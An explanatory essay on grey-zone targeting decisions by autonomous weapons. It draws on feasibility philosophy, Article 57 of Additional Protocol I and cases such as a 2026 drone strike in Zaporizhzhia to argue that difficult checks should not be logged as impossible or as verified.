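# Grey-zone decisions in autonomous targeting: partial feasibility, degrees of permission and the return to human judgement

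## Autonomous targeting and the cases between a clear yes and a clear no

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It engages a target, meaning it applies force to it, when its sensors detect something that matches a description people gave it in advance. Many attacks are easy to judge because they are physically impossible, plainly lawful or plainly forbidden. A grey-zone case is a possible attack that is none of these, because the weapon and the people behind it can do only part of what the attack requires. For example, they can identify the target but not with confidence, or they can stop the strike but perhaps not in time. In strategic studies, "grey zone" has a better-known use, covering hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage or the landing of troops without insignia. Grey-zone cases in targeting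 are unrelated and can arise in an ordinary, openly fought war.

### Weapons, operators and target profiles

States have not agreed on a common definition of an autonomous weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) noted this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and Tan (2026) found it was still the case in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The leading definitions are still similar. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) both describe a weapon that, once activated, can select and strike a target without further human action.

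By that test, the category includes older and simpler weapons than the word "autonomous" suggests. The ICRC counts mines, certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. The American directive excludes mines. A drone that only navigates by itself, or that homes in on a target a person has already chosen, does not qualify under either text.

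The operator is the person who activates the weapon and oversees it. The target profile is the description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A profile might combine the outline of a tank, the heat of its engine, and its speed and direction of travel. It describes a type of object, never an individual one.

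An operator who activates an autonomous weapon knows the target profile, the area and the time limit, but may not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when it will happen. Boulanin and colleagues explain that people can decide to use force further in advance than with older weapons, relying on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. Grey-zone cases arise when those assumptions turn out to be only partly true. The ICRC objects to saying that the weapon makes a "decision" when it strikes. A person decided to launch, and the machine then compares signals with a profile.

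Soldiers and diplomats often sort weapons by a person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, a person selects each target or approves each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The American directive uses roughly equivalent terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets its operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Supervised and unsupervised weapons both count as autonomous, since neither needs anyone's approval to strike.

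These labels have less legal weight than their popularity suggests. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), they are not universally agreed classifications, and the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can step in before the strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. The Washington think tank CSIS had already pointed out, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the phrase never appears in the policy. The label that fits a weapon can also change in mid-flight, because a supervised weapon has nobody on the loop while its radio link is down.

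A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how hard some cases are to classify. Russian operators launched a small fixed-wing drone, with about five others, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had no radio link back. The drone's software chose something to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks, but the drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, presents this as full autonomy because the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target and left the software to find something in a familiar category. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons-technology scholar calls the strike a less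 comprehensive form of autonomy, since people had selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point.

Under the American directive, whether the weapon was autonomous depends on what the operators selected. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it uses terminal guidance to hit a target that an operator has picked. Choosing a general class of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as picking a target. If the operators selected the station as the target, the tanks were an aim point within it and the weapon was semi-autonomous. If the station only marked the place to search, the software selected the target and the weapon was autonomous.

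### Three rules and three verdicts

Whichever label fits, three rules of the law of war govern the attack. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible (roughly, everything practicable at the time) to verify the target, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be protected or the civilian harm excessive.

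The ICRC holds that every strike by an autonomous weapon must satisfy these rules, and that the people who use the weapon must assess this when they activate it, for any strike that could follow, over the whole area and period. This reading leaves little room to launch first and resolve doubts about targets later.

A possible attack that is not a clear yes falls into one of three groups. The weapon may be unable to carry it out, as when the launcher is 60 km away and there is only enough fuel for 40 km. The attack may be forbidden, as when the vehicle in view is an ambulance full of wounded, even though it would be easy to hit. Or the weapon may be able to carry out the attack, but only with difficulty or in doubt. It is a mistake to treat attacks in this third group as impossible or forbidden just because those categories come with ready answers.

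A weapon's camera cannot make out the load on a parked lorry from 2,000 metres. A lower pass would show it, but would use some fuel and carry some risk that ground fire brings the weapon down. An operator who logs the check under the heading "impossible" treats it as one that nobody could be required to make, and so excuses himself from it. If the load was grain, the lorry's driver suffers for the mistake. The operator should have weighed the fuel and the risk to the weapon against the danger to the driver, but he skips that comparison by logging the check as impossible.

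Treating every doubtful case as forbidden causes a different problem. Suppose a warship's close-in gun detects an object skimming towards the ship at the speed of a missile, far from any shipping lane or air route, but the radar return is too ragged for a firm match. If any doubt made the shot unlawful, the crew would have to hold fire until they were certain, which might not happen until a missile hit the ship. In doubtful cases, the law presumes that persons, and objects normally in civilian use, are civilian. But the ICRC describes the task in such cases as assessing, in the particular circumstances, whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, and that assessment can change as the evidence improves. Unlike a second look at the ambulance, which changes nothing, a second look at the radar return may settle whether the crew can fire.

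Militaries have so far avoided most doubtful cases by limiting how they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC says they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The war in Ukraine is loosening those limits, largely because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Hindustan Times reports that both sides now routinely let software finish an attack on a target that a pilot has designated, and in September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Russia has gone further with the V2U drone, which can select and engage targets after launch. The versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer carried communications equipment that would suggest an operator controlled them. Salon cautions that drones with such functions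 appear to be a small percentage of the millions in use, and that no reliable count exists. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee says the recognition software still makes a significant number of errors, although Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv and wants to build the technology into more of its munitions in 2027. The United States is moving in the same direction. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the command is still a concept, but the US Army already has orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Treaty rules will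 not be in place first, because the Geneva conference of November 2026 gave states two years to draft an instrument and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), no mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### An invented case: the vehicle on the village road

In this hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering weapon to find mobile rocket launchers within a set area. The weapon circles and eventually detects a heavy vehicle on a road, half covered. At its present speed, the vehicle will reach a village in 90 seconds. The weapon's radio link to the operator works on and off.

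This case assumes that the launch was defensible and that the commander had good grounds to expect no civilian lorries in the area, although the road did not stay empty. Without that assumption the case would be less grey, because on the ICRC's reading, a person who activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle, when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, has launched an indiscriminate attack. The treaty that the ICRC wants would go further and confine such weapons to situations where no civilians are present, which would probably keep this one away from the village. Some grey-zone cases therefore result from a careless decision at launch.

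Identifying the vehicle is the first task that the weapon can do only in part. A rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature, so nobody has to work out how the enemy is currently using it, as they would with a hotel that houses troops for a week. The only doubt is whether this vehicle is a launcher. Many launchers are mounted on lorry chassis, and with half of the vehicle hidden, the sensors have the cab, wheels, engine heat and speed to go by, all of which could belong to an ordinary heavy lorry. In a close parallel, the ICRC says that a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over runs a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

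Striking without harming others is also only partly feasible, and it becomes less feasible as the vehicle approaches the houses. The road is open now, and the camera shows nobody near the vehicle. Once the vehicle is closer to the houses, the warhead would reach people indoors whom no camera shows, and any rockets on board may explode as well.

The weapon can also break off its dive until the last few seconds. The operator can order it to do so only while the link is up. Breaking off carries its own risk, because a launcher that reaches the village may fire from between the houses, where any later strike would endanger more people.

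The last option is to consult a person. The link may carry one blurred image to the operator and then drop before the answer comes back. Even with a steady signal, the operator would have to notice the alert, look, think and reply within the 90 seconds, seeing only as much of the vehicle as the camera can show.

Waiting can improve some of these four abilities while weakening others. If the weapon keeps circling, the sensors may get a better angle on the cover and the link may recover, which would improve both identification and consultation. Meanwhile, the vehicle gets closer to the village, and a strike becomes more likely to harm others. An immediate strike would endanger the fewest bystanders, but it would rely on the weakest evidence about the vehicle.

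## Feasibility as a matter of degree

On the village road, the weapon and its crew can only partly identify the vehicle, spare bystanders, call off the strike and consult a person. Philosophers have an account of partial abilities like these, developed to judge political proposals such as redistributing wealth. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They then distinguish binary feasibility, which is whether an agent can bring something about at all, from scalar feasibility, which is how likely the agent is to succeed.

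### Two tests

*Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) reproduces both tests in full. Under the binary test, it is feasible for an agent X to do something to bring about an outcome O in circumstances Z only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an action out altogether. Under the scalar test, it is more feasible for X to bring about one outcome than for Y to bring about another when, given the soft constraints, X is more likely to succeed if X tries than Y is if Y tries. Soft constraints make success less likely without ruling it out.

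Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the same two ideas as probabilities. An outcome is feasible in the binary sense if and only if some agent has an available action that gives it a chance above zero:

BF(O) iff ∃A P(O | A) > 0

Its scalar feasibility is its chance given the best available action:

SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

"Best" here means the action most likely to bring about the outcome, which may not be the wisest action. Suppose the crew has a 10% chance of identifying the vehicle if the weapon stays in its present orbit, and an 80% chance if it drops for a low pass. The scalar feasibility of identifying the vehicle is 0.8, even if the low pass is a bad idea for other reasons. An operator who prefers to stay in orbit and reports 10% is giving the chance of success on that course, not the feasibility of identifying the vehicle.

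The agent in these formulas can be a group, provided it has some way of making decisions together. In Lawford-Smith's example, one picker could never bring in all of a vineyard's grapes before they rot, but a fruit-pickers' union could. In targeting, the agent is the crew or the unit, and the weapon is one of its tools. If the unit has a second drone that can photograph the vehicle from the other side within the 90 seconds, the check is feasible for the unit even though this weapon's camera could never make it. A neighbouring brigade's drone does not make the check feasible if nobody can reach that brigade in time.

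Both tests assume that the agent tries. Other people's unwillingness counts as a soft constraint, so a colleague who is slow to answer the radio makes consultation less feasible. The agent's own unwillingness does not count, so an operator's reluctance to make a check does not make it less feasible. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's unwillingness so that people are not excused from a duty merely because they won't perform it.

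Lawford-Smith thinks the scalar notion is more useful than the binary one. A binary test removes options from consideration entirely, so a careful author will make it weak, and a weak test removes very little. Other philosophers use a stricter test, which counts an action as feasible only if it has a reasonable chance of success given that the agent tries. But suppose a woman is trapped by fire on an upper floor. Her chance of surviving a jump is poor, so the jump fails the test, yet she should jump if staying means certain death. The scalar measure handles this case better because her chance of surviving the jump is the same whether or not the building is on fire, and the fire changes only whether the jump is worth attempting.

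### Objections to the account

The political philosopher David Wiens argues that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, because money, institutions and motivation are all finite and so have hard limits. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that those limits were always hard constraints and that many soft ones remain. That seems right, but Wiens's better point, which Hamlin also makes, is that two things can each be feasible separately but infeasible together. Suppose two half-covered vehicles are on the road and the weapon has fuel for one low pass. The crew can check either vehicle but not both, so software that scored each vehicle separately would wrongly report that the crew could verify the pair. Silva's answer is to assess each outcome by itself first, and to consider which combinations are feasible for the agent only when deciding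 what to do. This works as long as the crew reaches the second step, which is easy to skip when the software presents one target at a time.

Judgements of feasibility also depend on what the person judging knows. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of the time. Space flight was always feasible absolutely, but it was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* makes a related complaint, that the leading accounts describe constraints from a third person's standpoint, when an account meant to guide action should start from the agent's. An investigator with the complete flight log may work out a week later that one pass from the east would have shown the load. The operator didn't have the log, so a fair assessment of his choice uses the chances he could have estimated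 during those 90 seconds.

The assumption that the agent tries has critics. Southwood, in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible?"*, means by "feasible" what people can bring themselves to do. This requires the ability to perform the act, as well as the capacities to decide on it because one believes one ought to, to try, and not to give up. His example is a bystander with a paralysing fear of heights, whose colleague is having a heart attack in the middle of a glass-bottomed bridge. The bystander would save her if he tried, but he can't take the first step. The rescue is therefore feasible if we assume that he tries, but not on Southwood's definition.

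The two definitions agree on most targeting decisions, since an operator can usually bring himself to order another look. They give different answers when an operator freezes, and then the choice of definition mainly affects what we may blame him for.

### Effort, chance and cost

People call a check difficult when it takes great effort, when it will probably fail, or when it means giving up a lot. The example of the half-covered vehicle shows that a check can be very difficult in one of these senses and easy in another.

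The operator has a recorded clip of the vehicle. He could spend a minute comparing the outline under the cover, frame by frame, with drawings of known launchers. This is exhausting, but for a trained operator it is about as likely to give the answer as a low pass. Another orbit at the present height takes one command and no concentration, but has only that 10% chance of working. A low pass also takes one command and will probably show the load, but gunners on the ground may shoot the weapon down.

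Lawford-Smith argues that effort does not make an action less feasible. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may spend all his time and money on it, but he can still do it. Putting everything on black at a casino is easy, yet the chance of doubling the money is slightly below half. She also treats cost as separate from feasibility. Flying in the nearest available fruit-pickers from several countries away is feasible, but may not be worth it.

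Effort can still affect the chance of success indirectly. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, an operator who tries as hard as he can will miss details that he would have caught at the start. This lowers his chance of success and so makes the check less feasible. If he were going to get the answer right anyway, his tiredness would not affect feasibility.

The three checks call for different responses. If the operator can get an answer by concentrating hard for a minute, he should do so. The further orbit has almost no downside, so he may as well order it, though he shouldn't count on it. Before ordering the low pass, he has to weigh the loss of the weapon against the danger to a driver who may be a civilian. If he writes only "identification difficult" in the log, his commander can't tell which of these situations he faced.

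### Two errors in recording a partial check

Software often stores the result of a check as yes or no. With partial feasibility, this leads to two errors.

In the first case, the system treats a difficult check as impossible, as the operator did when he logged the lower pass over the parked lorry. Suppose the designers allow 20 seconds for identification. If the camera gets no clear view in that time, the software marks the check "unavailable" and the engagement continues. The duty to check "where possible" then lapses without anyone deciding that it should.

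In the second case, the system treats a difficult check as done. The software compares the vehicle with the target profile and produces a score at which matches are right 80% of the time. That is above the cut-off, so the screen shows "verified" and the duty counts as met. The chance of error can grow as the software adds further checks. If another check, also right 80% of the time, finds no civilians nearby, the operator sees two green ticks, but the chance that both results are right is only 64%, assuming their errors are independent.

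Both errors end the search for better evidence. Designers could prevent them by storing the estimated chance that each result is right, the better checks that were still available, and what those checks would have required.

### From "unverifiable" to "permitted"

The error of treating a hard check as impossible fits neatly into an argument that may tempt a crew under pressure:

1. A duty binds only if it can be met.
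2. The target cannot be fully verified here.
3. So the duty to verify does not bind.
4. So the attack may proceed.

The opening premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) state that an agent ought to do something in given circumstances only if the agent can do it in those circumstances, where "can" means that it is feasible. The principle is plausible, but how much it excuses depends on how strictly "can" is defined. If any chance above zero is enough, the crew can make a check that has a 10% chance of success, and their duty to make it remains. To cancel the duty, "can" has to mean something like "has a good chance of succeeding". The principle is then much less obvious, because a rescue team with a one-in-five chance of reaching trapped miners is still obliged to try.

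Southwood's later paper adds that "ought" implies "feasible" when people use it to settle what they themselves are to do, because there is no point in deciding on something one can't bring oneself to do, but not when they use it to hold someone to account. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Bill still deserves criticism, particularly if he could easily have taken steps earlier to become less selfish. Southwood leaves open whether criticism requires that earlier opportunity. An operator who freezes may likewise be open to criticism if he knew he was unfit for the shift and didn't ask to be relieved.

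The step from the second line to the third goes wrong because of the word "fully". If the crew can't reach certainty, it follows at most that they have no duty to reach it. They can still study the clip, order another pass or ask for a second camera, and they still have a duty to do these things. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible, but it doesn't require certainty. Southwood mentions that people may confuse the principle with the false idea that nobody ought to try to do what is infeasible.

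Even if every further check is impossible and the duty to verify has lapsed, it doesn't follow that the crew may attack. Verification is a condition on attacking, so a crew can meet the requirement either by verifying the target well enough or by not attacking. When verification is impossible, they can still meet it by holding fire, so the principle that duties must be possible to meet doesn't permit an attack. Similarly, a pharmacist who can't read the dose on a prescription and can't reach the doctor has no duty to read it, but she still may not guess.

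An attack on an imperfectly verified target may still be permissible if the existing evidence is good enough. But the crew has to show that it is, and they can't do so by pointing out that further checks are impossible, since that only means they won't get better evidence.

The reply that the crew can always refrain holds only up to a certain time. Once the weapon is in the last seconds of its dive, or if the link is down and the weapon can't break off by itself, the operator can't stop the strike. Telling him that he ought to is then pointless, in the sense of "ought" that settles what to do. Earlier, though, the commander could have refrained from launching or sent a weapon that he could recall. Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as changing over time, partly with what people do beforehand. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today, but she can enrol in a class today and speak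 it later. The commander's choice at launch likewise affected what the operator could do 20 minutes later, so any judgement of whether the attacker can refrain has to include the launch.

### When holding fire costs lives

The argument fails most clearly when little is lost by holding fire. Suppose instead that rockets have been falling on a town for ten minutes from the direction of the village road, and that the half-covered vehicle may be the launcher moving to a new firing position. The weapon is there to protect the townspeople. If the crew holds fire and the vehicle is the launcher, people in the town will probably die.

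Holding fire is highly feasible for the crew, because if they choose to break off, the weapon will almost certainly break off. If they say that they couldn't hold fire, that is false, taken literally. Silva makes the same point about American senators. A senator who votes for a good health bill may lose the next election, but voting for it is still feasible. The crew can truthfully say that the consequences of holding fire would have been too serious. That is a claim about what was at stake, and they have to defend it by comparing the danger to the town with the danger to the driver.

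A better version of the crew's defence uses co-feasibility. They have a duty to protect the town and a duty not to kill a driver who may be a civilian, and they could meet either duty but perhaps not both. If they can't meet both, and "ought" implies "can", they have no overall duty to do both, so one has to give way. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish which one. An argument for sparing the driver is that the crew would kill him themselves, while the enemy would be responsible for deaths in the town. An argument for protecting the town is that this is the crew's assigned job, and the people there have done nothing to expose themselves to the rockets either.

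The duties may also conflict less than they seem to. If a siren can get most people into shelters within a minute, or if the crew can follow the vehicle through the village and strike on the far side, waiting risks much less harm. A crew that relies on the conflict of duties has to show that it considered such options.

The impossibility of verifying the target does little to justify the strike, as two variations of the case show. If the vehicle were just as hard to identify but no rockets threatened the town, the strike would be hard to defend. If rockets did threaten the town but the crew could identify the vehicle with a five-second look that gave it no time to escape, they would have to look before firing. If the original strike is justified, it is because of the danger to the town, the strength of the evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, and the lack of time or of other means.

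### What difficulty changes

Difficulty matters most directly to blame. An operator who studies a blurred clip for a minute and honestly mistakes a crane for a launch rail deserves less blame than one who makes the same mistake with a clear picture. Southwood notes that some philosophers think even infeasibility only excuses a failure and doesn't remove the duty. The excuse covers only what was difficult at the time, so it won't protect a commander who sent a weapon with a poor camera when a better one was available. Southwood lists other ways to respond to justified criticism, including apologising, compensating those harmed and making sure one can do better in future. Even with an excuse, the crew would owe all of these to the family of a lorry driver killed by mistake.

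Difficulty also affects how much effort and expense a crew owes. They needn't risk the weapon on a low pass that could not change their decision, but they should accept a good deal of trouble and some loss when a life depends on the answer. There may be an upper limit to what they owe. Lichtenberg's *Oughts and Cans*, which discusses what well-off people owe to the very poor, challenges the view that morality demands what it demands, however hard people find it to comply. Her argument carries over only weakly to a person who is about to use lethal force. A donor can reasonably say that she has given enough, but a crew that finds checking tiring can less easily say that it has checked enough, because it could also decide not to fire.

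When the crew compares its options, it should weigh their chances of success as well as the stakes. Lawford-Smith points out that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be very good. Following the vehicle through the village might have only a 30% chance of ending in a clear view on open ground. That could still be the best choice if the town's people are in shelters and the present evidence is weak.

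None of this changes what is under the cover. If the vehicle is a grain lorry, its driver is a civilian, and the difficulty of identifying it from the air does not reduce his protection. The difficulty of checking also doesn't strengthen the evidence the crew already has. If there is a 60% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, the chance is still 60% after the crew establishes that it can't find out more.

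## What the law of war means by "feasible"

Lawford-Smith treats the drawbacks of an action as separate from its feasibility. On her account, a low pass to photograph the half-covered vehicle is feasible even if gunners will probably shoot the weapon down afterwards. In the law of war, however, the risk to the weapon helps determine whether the check is feasible, so a crew might not have to make a check with drawbacks that are too great. The crew's duty therefore depends on which drawbacks it may count.

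### The text of Article 57

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military objectives, that they are not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack.

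Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires the same people to "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", that is, in choosing weapons and how to use them. The precautions are meant to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians.

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The rule does not use the word "feasible", but the duty arises only when one of these conditions "becomes apparent", so an attacker who can see nothing after launch will rarely have to cancel.

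The rule on verification also binds states outside the treaty because it is customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. Read literally, the rule has an attacker first verify that the target is not civilian. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reverses this order because the Protocol defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. On his reading, an attacker should first establish that the target is a military objective, or a person they may lawfully attack, and then check that no other rule protects it.

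At the conference that drafted the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought that only high commands could realistically carry these duties. According to Sari, most state practice is now against that limit. Under the British military manual, the duty applies even to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion over the attack. On the village road, the duty covers the commander who chose the weapon and the area, and the operator while he can still call the weapon off.

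### Practicable in the circumstances

The Protocol does not define "feasible", but Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and other states defined it in declarations they made when ratifying the Protocol. On their definition, a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces at that moment, and both military and humanitarian considerations count. Two later treaties, on incendiary weapons and on mines, contain the same definition. To decide whether the low pass over the village road is feasible, the crew has to consider both the survival of the weapon, which is a military consideration, and the life of a possible civilian driver, which is a humanitarian one.

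The drafters meant to create a duty of effort. The ICRC had offered them one version in which attackers "shall ensure" that they have identified the objectives correctly, and another in which they would take all reasonable steps to do so. Britain objected that "shall ensure" created an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and the conference settled on feasibility. An attacker who makes every practicable check and still hits a grain lorry has therefore not broken this rule, while one who checks nothing has broken it even if the target turns out to be a rocket launcher.

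Sari's list of military considerations that an attacker may take into account includes the risk to troops who would have to gather more information, competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft, and the availability of weapons. The New Zealand manual has a similar list, and adds how complete and reliable the existing information is. As a result, the same rule requires different things of different attackers.

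Equipment makes the most obvious difference. Forces have to use what they have, whether that is an army's surveillance drone over the road or a militia's binoculars. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets. The lawyer Kimberley Trapp goes further and argues that states must develop such capabilities in proportion to their resources.

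Attackers are also judged only on the information they could reasonably have had. Britain declared on ratification that commanders necessarily decide based on their assessment of the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked whether someone in the attacker's circumstances, with the information available to the attacker, could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. An operator might therefore be faulted for not reading a report that was in the next room.

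The checks required depend on the time available. A crew with 90 seconds has to make only the checks that fit into that time, but if the same vehicle were parked under a tree for the day, they would have to make whatever checks a day allows. Earlier checks also become unreliable over a long interval, and the duty continues until the strike. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, attackers have to keep reassessing a target until they strike, even after it has been put on an approved list.

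Courts have left attackers some freedom in how they gather evidence but have insisted on evidence about the particular target. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried General Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence of military positions inside the walls and found none. A bare claim that enemy forces might have been there was no defence. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo, the judges held that the kind of zone in which attacks took place did not make them lawful. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the target's identity and activity.

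### Verification in four parts

The treaty doesn't list the steps of verification, so Sari derives four from its wording and history. An attacker first gathers information about the possible target and its surroundings, then assesses how reliable that information is. Next, he characterises the target legally by deciding whether it fits the definition of a military objective. Finally, he individuates it by confirming that what he is about to strike is the target he has assessed.

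Article 57 explicitly mentions only the legal characterisation. The need to gather information follows from the word "verify", since verifying a claim means finding evidence for it. Assessing reliability is a separate step because plentiful evidence can still be poor. The first feasible precaution listed in the US Defense Department's manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind the assessment. The case for individuation rests on the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular things, not kinds of thing. In Sari's example, which is close to the village road case, knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a particular vehicle is a launcher rather than a lorry.

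NATO staffs spread these steps over a long process when they plan attacks in advance. Analysts compile a file on a possible target, others test the intelligence in it, and a board or commander validates the target as lawful. These checks, perhaps made weeks before the attack, concern the target as the file describes it. Just before the strike, the crew must still positively identify the object in front of them as the validated target. Sari argues that the attackers have fully performed the duty only once the crew has done this.

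An autonomous weapon removes the person from that last step. When people have already picked a target, individuation means matching a file to an object on the ground. With an autonomous weapon there is no such file, so the weapon has to determine whether an object it has just detected belongs to the category its operators chose.

### Who does what: the Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari compares two configurations, modelled on real Israeli weapons, to show how the four steps divide between people and machine.

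The Harpy is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. It flies to a set area, circles, and compares any radar emission it detects with a stored library of hostile systems. If the emission matches, the Harpy dives at the source, but aborts if the radar switches off before impact. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

People complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, building the library and setting how certain a match must be. The Harpy gathers part of the information, tests it against the required level of certainty, and individuates the target by establishing that a particular emitter is a hostile radar. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the emission the Harpy detects is the feature that defines the category. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it confirms the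 match, so it does not have to track the target over time.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with software that learns what a type of target looks like and recognises it through a camera. In standard use, the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer says the user's policy determines whether a bomb may switch to another object if it can't find its own. Sari imagines a more autonomous version, which searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It detects objects, classifies them, ranks those that qualify, tracks the one it will attack, and confirms the match before it strikes.

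People still characterise the categories in advance and set the required certainty and the order of priority. But this weapon does more than the Harpy. It recognises guns by visible features that guns usually have, so its reliability depends on how well those features indicate that an object belongs to the legal category. It also has to keep track of the right object between detecting and striking it. Sari warns that if the software adjusts its own profiles or thresholds during use, it becomes hard to say whether the software is applying a legal characterisation made by people or making a new one.

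The weapon on the village road is much more like the imagined SPICE-250 than like the Harpy. Its target profile consists of proxies for "rocket launcher" that ordinary lorries also match, so most of the doubt arises after launch. A Harpy's crew can do most of the legal thinking before launch because little else emits signals like those of a hostile radar.

Sari concludes from this that nobody can fully discharge the duty of verification when they activate an autonomous weapon. The duty concerns the specific object that the weapon will strike, and part of it remains unmet until the weapon has found that object. He argues that attackers also can't complete the assessment of proportionality or the choice of means before launch, because the harm to bystanders depends on which object the weapon strikes and where that object is.

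The planners keep all these duties after launch. Sari gives them three options. They can have the weapon send sensor data back so that people can make the remaining assessments, which slows the attack. They can automate the assessments, but current systems do not assess proportionality well enough. Or they can programme the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk, which makes it less useful.

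### The ICRC's case for verification before launch

The ICRC places the whole assessment earlier, at activation. It argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that an autonomous weapon acts without them once it is active, so an attack on whatever triggers the weapon begins at activation. It points to the amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

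This timing restricts the choice of targets. The ICRC argues that commanders may use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. A military radar meets that condition, but a hotel that houses troops does not, because the troops may have left by the time the weapon arrives.

Sari objects that the ICRC's line between technical tasks, which machines may perform, and legal ones, which they may not, is hard to draw. A weapon that matches sensor data with a profile at a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are parts of the legal duty. He also thinks that if a person must make every legal determination before launch, and individuation cannot happen before launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, so in his view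 it must accept that a machine may carry out part of the assessment. Sari thinks Article 57 allows this, because it specifies who bears the duty and not which tools they may use.

This dilemma is less of a problem for the ICRC's position than Sari suggests. The ICRC also requires people to judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful, and a commander can make that judgement before launch. Suppose he has established that, for the next hour, the only ships in a closed stretch of sea are enemy warships. He doesn't know which ship the weapon will strike, but he knows that it will be a military objective. The weapon still chooses the particular ship, but it doesn't have to resolve any doubt about that ship's status.

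The commander on the village road has no such knowledge, since lorries use roads. On the ICRC's view, he should not have launched if a civilian lorry was reasonably foreseeable. Sari's reading leaves more room to launch, but only if the weapon and the crew can carry out the remaining checks.

If verification may continue after launch, a commander may be tempted to launch on thin information and leave the remaining checks to the software. If it must all happen before launch, the rule on verification offers little guidance when an unexpected lorry turns up ten minutes later. The ICRC does address that case by calling for human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time. To guard against both problems, a state could reasonably require an assessment of all foreseeable strikes before launch and further checks on each object that the weapon finds.

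### Choosing a weapon that cannot check

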